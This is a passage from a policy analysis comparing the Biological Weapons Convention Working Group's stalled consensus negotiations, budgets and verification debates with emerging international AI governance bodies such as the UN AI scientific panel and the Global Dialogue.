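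Russia's objections have stopped the annual meeting from discussing anything of substance since 2022, so giving the meeting more power would help only if it could do its work. Under the October 2025 draft, the meeting would approve the cooperation mechanism's projects every year, so the same objections might also hold up grants for laboratories. The tactic extends beyond biological weapons. In November 2026, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observer rights had disrupted another arms control conference.

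Changes in American policy have added new disputes. In 2022 the United States wanted the Review Conference to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them but mentioned no other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference to them. China, which had wanted "endorse", said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The United States has also begun to question wording on legally binding measures, although it had suggested binding declarations itself less than three years earlier.

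In February Guthrie wrote that just a few delegations were holding up progress, and in August he named Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. That seems fair for the blocked meetings, but in August the United States alone objected to several paragraphs. Because the rule requires everyone's agreement at the end, a change of government in any participating country during a four-year negotiation could prevent a deal.

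### The money

Even governments that like the package have to pay for it. In August 2025 the Implementation Support Unit estimated that the working group on verification, meeting for 20 days a year, would cost about $600,000 annually, not counting extra staff. Guthrie put this at roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget, which implies a budget of about $2 million:

$600,000 ÷ 0.30 = $2 million

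He also reported estimates that the first phase of the reforms, including both mechanisms, would cost $4 million to $6 million a year, two to three times the current budget. Inspections would cost far more, and nobody has estimated their cost yet.

These sums are small for 189 countries. Even $6 million is less than a tenth of what the chemical weapons organisation planned to spend in 2025. But many finance ministries apply a rule of zero growth to international bodies, so they focus on the budget doubling or tripling, however small it was. States parties also set the budget by consensus, so a government that accepts the reforms in principle can still block the funding. Littlewood and Lentzos wrote that if some governments really cannot accept any rise in their contributions, "work may as well end now".

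### The final session

At the end of the August session the group had five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic, but on his last working day in Geneva he warned his colleagues that "if we don't find an agreement, the whole process risks imploding". Governments would then be back where they were in 2021, before they agreed to discuss verification.

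In *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie noted that negotiators make their final compromises only when time is short, but that other talks had failed because they left too much for the last days. He doubted that many governments would pay for another four years of meetings if the Working Group failed.

Some delegates had begun to ask openly whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Governments could develop science advice and investigations of alleged attacks under it, and because it has no equivalent of Article X, they would not have to balance two mechanisms against each other. But the Protocol does not ban making or keeping the weapons, so work under it would do little about a secret programme like the Soviet one, the problem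 verification is meant to solve. Developing countries would also have less reason to take part if cooperation were no longer on the agenda.

Moving the talks to another forum would not end the old disputes either. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. In *中俄等18国发表联合声明*, the Chinese journalist 闫 (2026) reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called in October 2026 for a review of the guidelines for those investigations. They argued that the guidelines had hardly changed since 1990, although science and the threats had. The request may be reasonable, but it could also start a new argument about when and how investigators may act.

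The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 without an agreed report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. The session was due to end on 11 December, and its outcome was still open.

If delegates adopt the report, they will still need to agree again at the Review Conference in 2027. In August, Meyer suggested that they write some of the decisions so that the conference could put them into effect at once. Otherwise, the conference might only start another process, whose results would have to wait until the 2032 conference. The annual meeting of 14 to 16 December 2026 is due to set the dates for the 2027 conference, and could do so even if Russia again limited the meeting to formal business.

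## What the comparison with AI institutions shows

Writers on AI governance mostly cite the Convention as a warning against promises that nobody can check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The paper concludes that AI agreements will need strong verification, possibly including short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring. Its main evidence from biology is the Soviet weapons programme, which came to light because scientists defected.

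Inspectors do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and, according to the same paper, went on using chemical weapons. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, so the inspectors' findings led to little punishment. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that inspectors can establish facts but rely on governments to act on them.

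Inspectors also need access to secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected the 2001 protocol partly to protect proprietary information. The American ambassador, Mahley, also complained that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" at sites it did not have to declare. Opening more sites would have met Mahley's complaint but exposed more secrets. An AI inspectorate would face the same trade-off if it needed access to code and data centres, as Wasil and colleagues think it might.

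James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, is more sceptical. He argues that every additional participant makes a meaningful agreement harder to reach, that the United Nations is the wrong place to start, and that calls for AI agreements are premature. He says that governments do not share a sense of the danger and that nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that would last. He would rather add to existing treaties such as the Convention.

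The Working Group's record supports only part of this. Because decisions require consensus, each of the 189 members adds a possible veto. But the United States ended the protocol talks in 2001 and Russia halted the 2024 plan, and Lewis's smaller meeting would have to include both countries. Agreements between two countries can also fail, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. And adding to the Convention requires the kind of negotiation the Working Group has held since 2023.

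Early choices can also be hard to reverse. Governments left verification out of the Convention when the United States had already given up its biological weapons and saw little military use for them. The discovery of the Soviet programme showed that promises could not be relied on, but the Convention still has no verification system after half a century. This is a reason to settle voting rules and inspection rights early in any AI agreement. But insisting on inspections in 1972 might have meant no treaty at all.

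Neither Lewis nor Wasil and colleagues discuss the Working Group, and no published work appears to use it as a model for AI. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from the Working Group's record and from what the AI bodies have done so far.

### AI institutions built in steps

Governments are building international AI institutions both inside and outside the UN. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for both. Outside the UN, countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Institutes from nine countries and the European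 Commission later launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to work together on technical questions.

The UN General Assembly adopted the rules for the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote on the panel's proposed members. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Under the Working Group's rules, the American objection alone could have stopped the appointments.

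Winning a vote does not, however, secure the cooperation of the countries that lost it. The United States is one of two countries that together hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Rules for AI would therefore achieve little without American support, although a panel can still assess AI without it.

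Ukraine's abstention in the vote on the AI panel's members shows a risk for the Convention's science committee. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, and the list passed anyway. The Working Group also plans to have governments adopt the committee's members as a single list. If they do that by consensus, an objection to one Russian or Ukrainian scientist could leave all 25 seats empty.

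The Assembly also had an official who could draw up the list. It asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend people for three-year terms, with no more than two from the same country or the same employer. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Nominations were not limited to governments, whereas the Convention's committee would draw only on government nominees.

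This openness was a compromise. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have more say over nominations and some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

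Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their terms. The resolution sets no penalty for failing to do so, a gap that also troubled delegates in the Working Group. The panel's independence is still disputed despite the disclosure rule. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported close ties between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses.

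Governments have less control over the text of the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The first report appeared in January 2025, an update in October, and the second full report in February 2026.

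The UN panel has also moved quickly. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement. The Convention's science mechanism will take much longer even if the Review Conference creates it in 2027 and its experts start work the next year:

| Stage | Science mechanism | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle | December 2022 | September 2024 |
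| Governments approve the design | 2027 at the earliest | August 2025 |
| First report | 2028 at the earliest | July 2026 (preliminary) |
| Fuller report | 2032 (five-year compilation) | 2027 |
| Time from decision to first report | At least five years | One year and nine months |

Consensus only partly explains the difference. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should adopt its working methods. In February 2026 Britain was still urging the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements. The Working Group's delegates have been trying to settle such questions in advance, down to how to fill a vacancy. That takes years, but it leaves less to argue about once the experts start work.

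A faster report is also not always better. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years to produce each assessment, partly because outside experts and governments review the drafts. The AI panel has a year, and Oweke notes that the short briefs it may issue between reports get less scrutiny.

The UN gave the panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General must staff it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions as long as these are public. The Working Group is still arguing over whether anyone but a state party may donate to its cooperation fund. The network of institutes has less need for a common budget because its members are government-backed offices that already have staff.

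The AI bodies have given developing countries seats and a chance to speak, but little money. One of the UN panel's two co-chairs must come from a developing country, and the resolution encourages donors to pay for travel. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, where participants called for more investment in computing power and skills. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, pressed for financing and measurable progress in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

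The Convention's plans are more concrete. Besides the cooperation fund, the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft proposes an international laboratory network to arrange training and partnerships. Wasil and colleagues recommend sharing benefits in this way because it gives governments a reason to join an agreement. The UN panel offers much less, but a dispute over grants could not delay it.

None of the AI bodies checks whether anyone is keeping their commitments. The UN resolution excludes military AI and does not mention verification. The nearest thing to a next step is a set of consultations in which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will look for "common understandings" on priorities. That Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

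The institutes could contribute methods for testing AI models, which inspectors might one day use. Their network still had its original ten members in 2026, according to the UK's institute (UK AISI, 2026). The members included the United States, despite its opposition to the UN panel, but not China. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

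### The case for small steps and three objections

The main argument for small steps is that they create staff, routines and trust, which make later steps easier. Ambassador Bencini made a similar point in August 2026 when he described the Convention's two mechanisms as "the first step towards creating a more solid institutional framework" (CBW Events). Some evidence supports this argument. The support unit that governments created in 2006 now services the negotiations, and most of the planned reforms depend on it. In AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio brought his experience of leading the International AI Safety Report to his later role as a co-chair of the UN panel.

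Trust is harder to build this way. The Convention's members have exchanged reports since the 1980s and met every year for most of this century, yet Russia still accused the United States of weapons work in Ukraine. Small steps can keep people and procedures in place until relations improve, but they probably cannot improve relations among rivals by themselves.

Critics can object that governments tie the steps together, so one veto stops them all, as happened to the two mechanisms in 2024. But the links also help win agreement, because they give governments that care about only one mechanism a reason to support both.

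But a package is much riskier under consensus, where any one state can block it. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in a single resolution, and American opposition did not stop either. Using several forums also limits the damage if one fails, since the International AI Safety Report would have gone ahead even without the UN panel. Governments can also work around a blocked body. Wasil and colleagues describe how other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted their own controls outside it after Russia impeded updates to its control lists.

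Having several forums has drawbacks too. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* points out that a central body would be more efficient and have more political power, but might be slow and brittle. With many bodies, governments can choose whichever suits them, which may help or harm. A sensible compromise would be to start scientific advice as soon as governments accept it, and reserve bargaining for burdensome duties, such as admitting inspectors.

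Another objection is that weak bodies reduce the pressure for strong ones, because a government can point to a panel or a yearly meeting as proof that it is acting. The Convention's history gives this objection only limited support. The confidence-building measures of 1986 were weak, but five years later the states parties set up VEREX and went on to negotiate a protocol. They did neglect verification after creating the support unit in 2006, but the American rejection of 2001 had already ended talks on it.

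Delegates have tried to write safeguards against the danger into their texts. The 2022 mandate leaves the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate intact, and the October 2025 draft states that voluntary transparency activities "are not a substitute for verification". These clauses help a government that wants to reopen the question of verification, but they cannot force others to negotiate.

A fixed date for reconsidering a weak body may do more to strengthen it. At a review during its 2027–28 session, the General Assembly can decide whether and how the AI panel and the Dialogue continue, which gives governments an occasion to ask for stronger powers. According to a United Nations transcript from August 2026, delegates to the Working Group have discussed letting the Review Conference decide whether to renew the science mechanism. But if renewal needs consensus, one government could end the mechanism by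 refusing, and the mechanism's supporters might accept a weaker version to save it.

The last objection is that AI changes too fast for institutions that take their main decisions every five years. Annual reports, which the AI panel produces and the Convention's experts would too, partly answer this. But getting advice more often does not speed up decisions, and the AI panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's report goes to the Dialogue, which meets for at most two days a year and ends with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

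A better reply is to separate lasting rules from details that will need revision. The Convention defines what it bans by purpose, so it already covers viruses designed with AI. A limit on computing power, by contrast, could soon be out of date. Lewis is probably right that nobody can yet set lasting thresholds for AI, but an agreement could let a technical body revise the thresholds by vote between major conferences. The Convention has no such body, and its members disagree about whether their annual meeting may take decisions.

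### Where the analogy fails

The Working Group started from a ban that almost every country had accepted. No comparable treaty prohibits a whole class of AI systems, so the AI bodies are collecting evidence before governments have agreed on what to forbid. One advantage of this order is that governments could design the rules and the checks together, which they failed to do when they wrote the Convention in 1972. But until governments agree on rules, inspectors would have no violations to look for.

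A ban on biological weapons was also easier to accept. Guthrie credits the Convention with a major part in keeping the weapons from becoming widespread, while Lewis credits the weapons' own drawbacks, since they are hard to deploy and may infect the side that uses them. Both are probably right, but to the extent that Lewis is right, governments gave up something they did not much want. They do want AI, and the American delegate who objected to the UN panel said that such technologies would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

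A ban based on purpose would also miss some of the risks. It could cover a government that uses AI to design a weapon, but not a developer with peaceful aims whose system becomes powerful enough to escape human control, a risk Wasil discusses. Rules to prevent this loss of control would have to cover how people build and test AI, much as safety rules cover aircraft.

Companies develop most advanced AI, whereas the worst breach of the Convention was a secret government programme. An AI treaty would bind governments, which would then have to pass laws to bind the companies. Because so much of the computing power is in two countries, an agreement between their governments could cover most of the largest systems without the consent of 187 others.

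Verification might be easier too, at least at first. Wasil describes proposals to monitor advanced chips as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. Chips, unlike bacteria, do not multiply, and a developer needs a great many to train a leading model. A trained model, however, is a file that anyone with access can copy without changing the original. Inspectors could therefore count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether a model had been copied, just as laboratory inspectors may be unable to tell whether bacteria have been taken and grown elsewhere.
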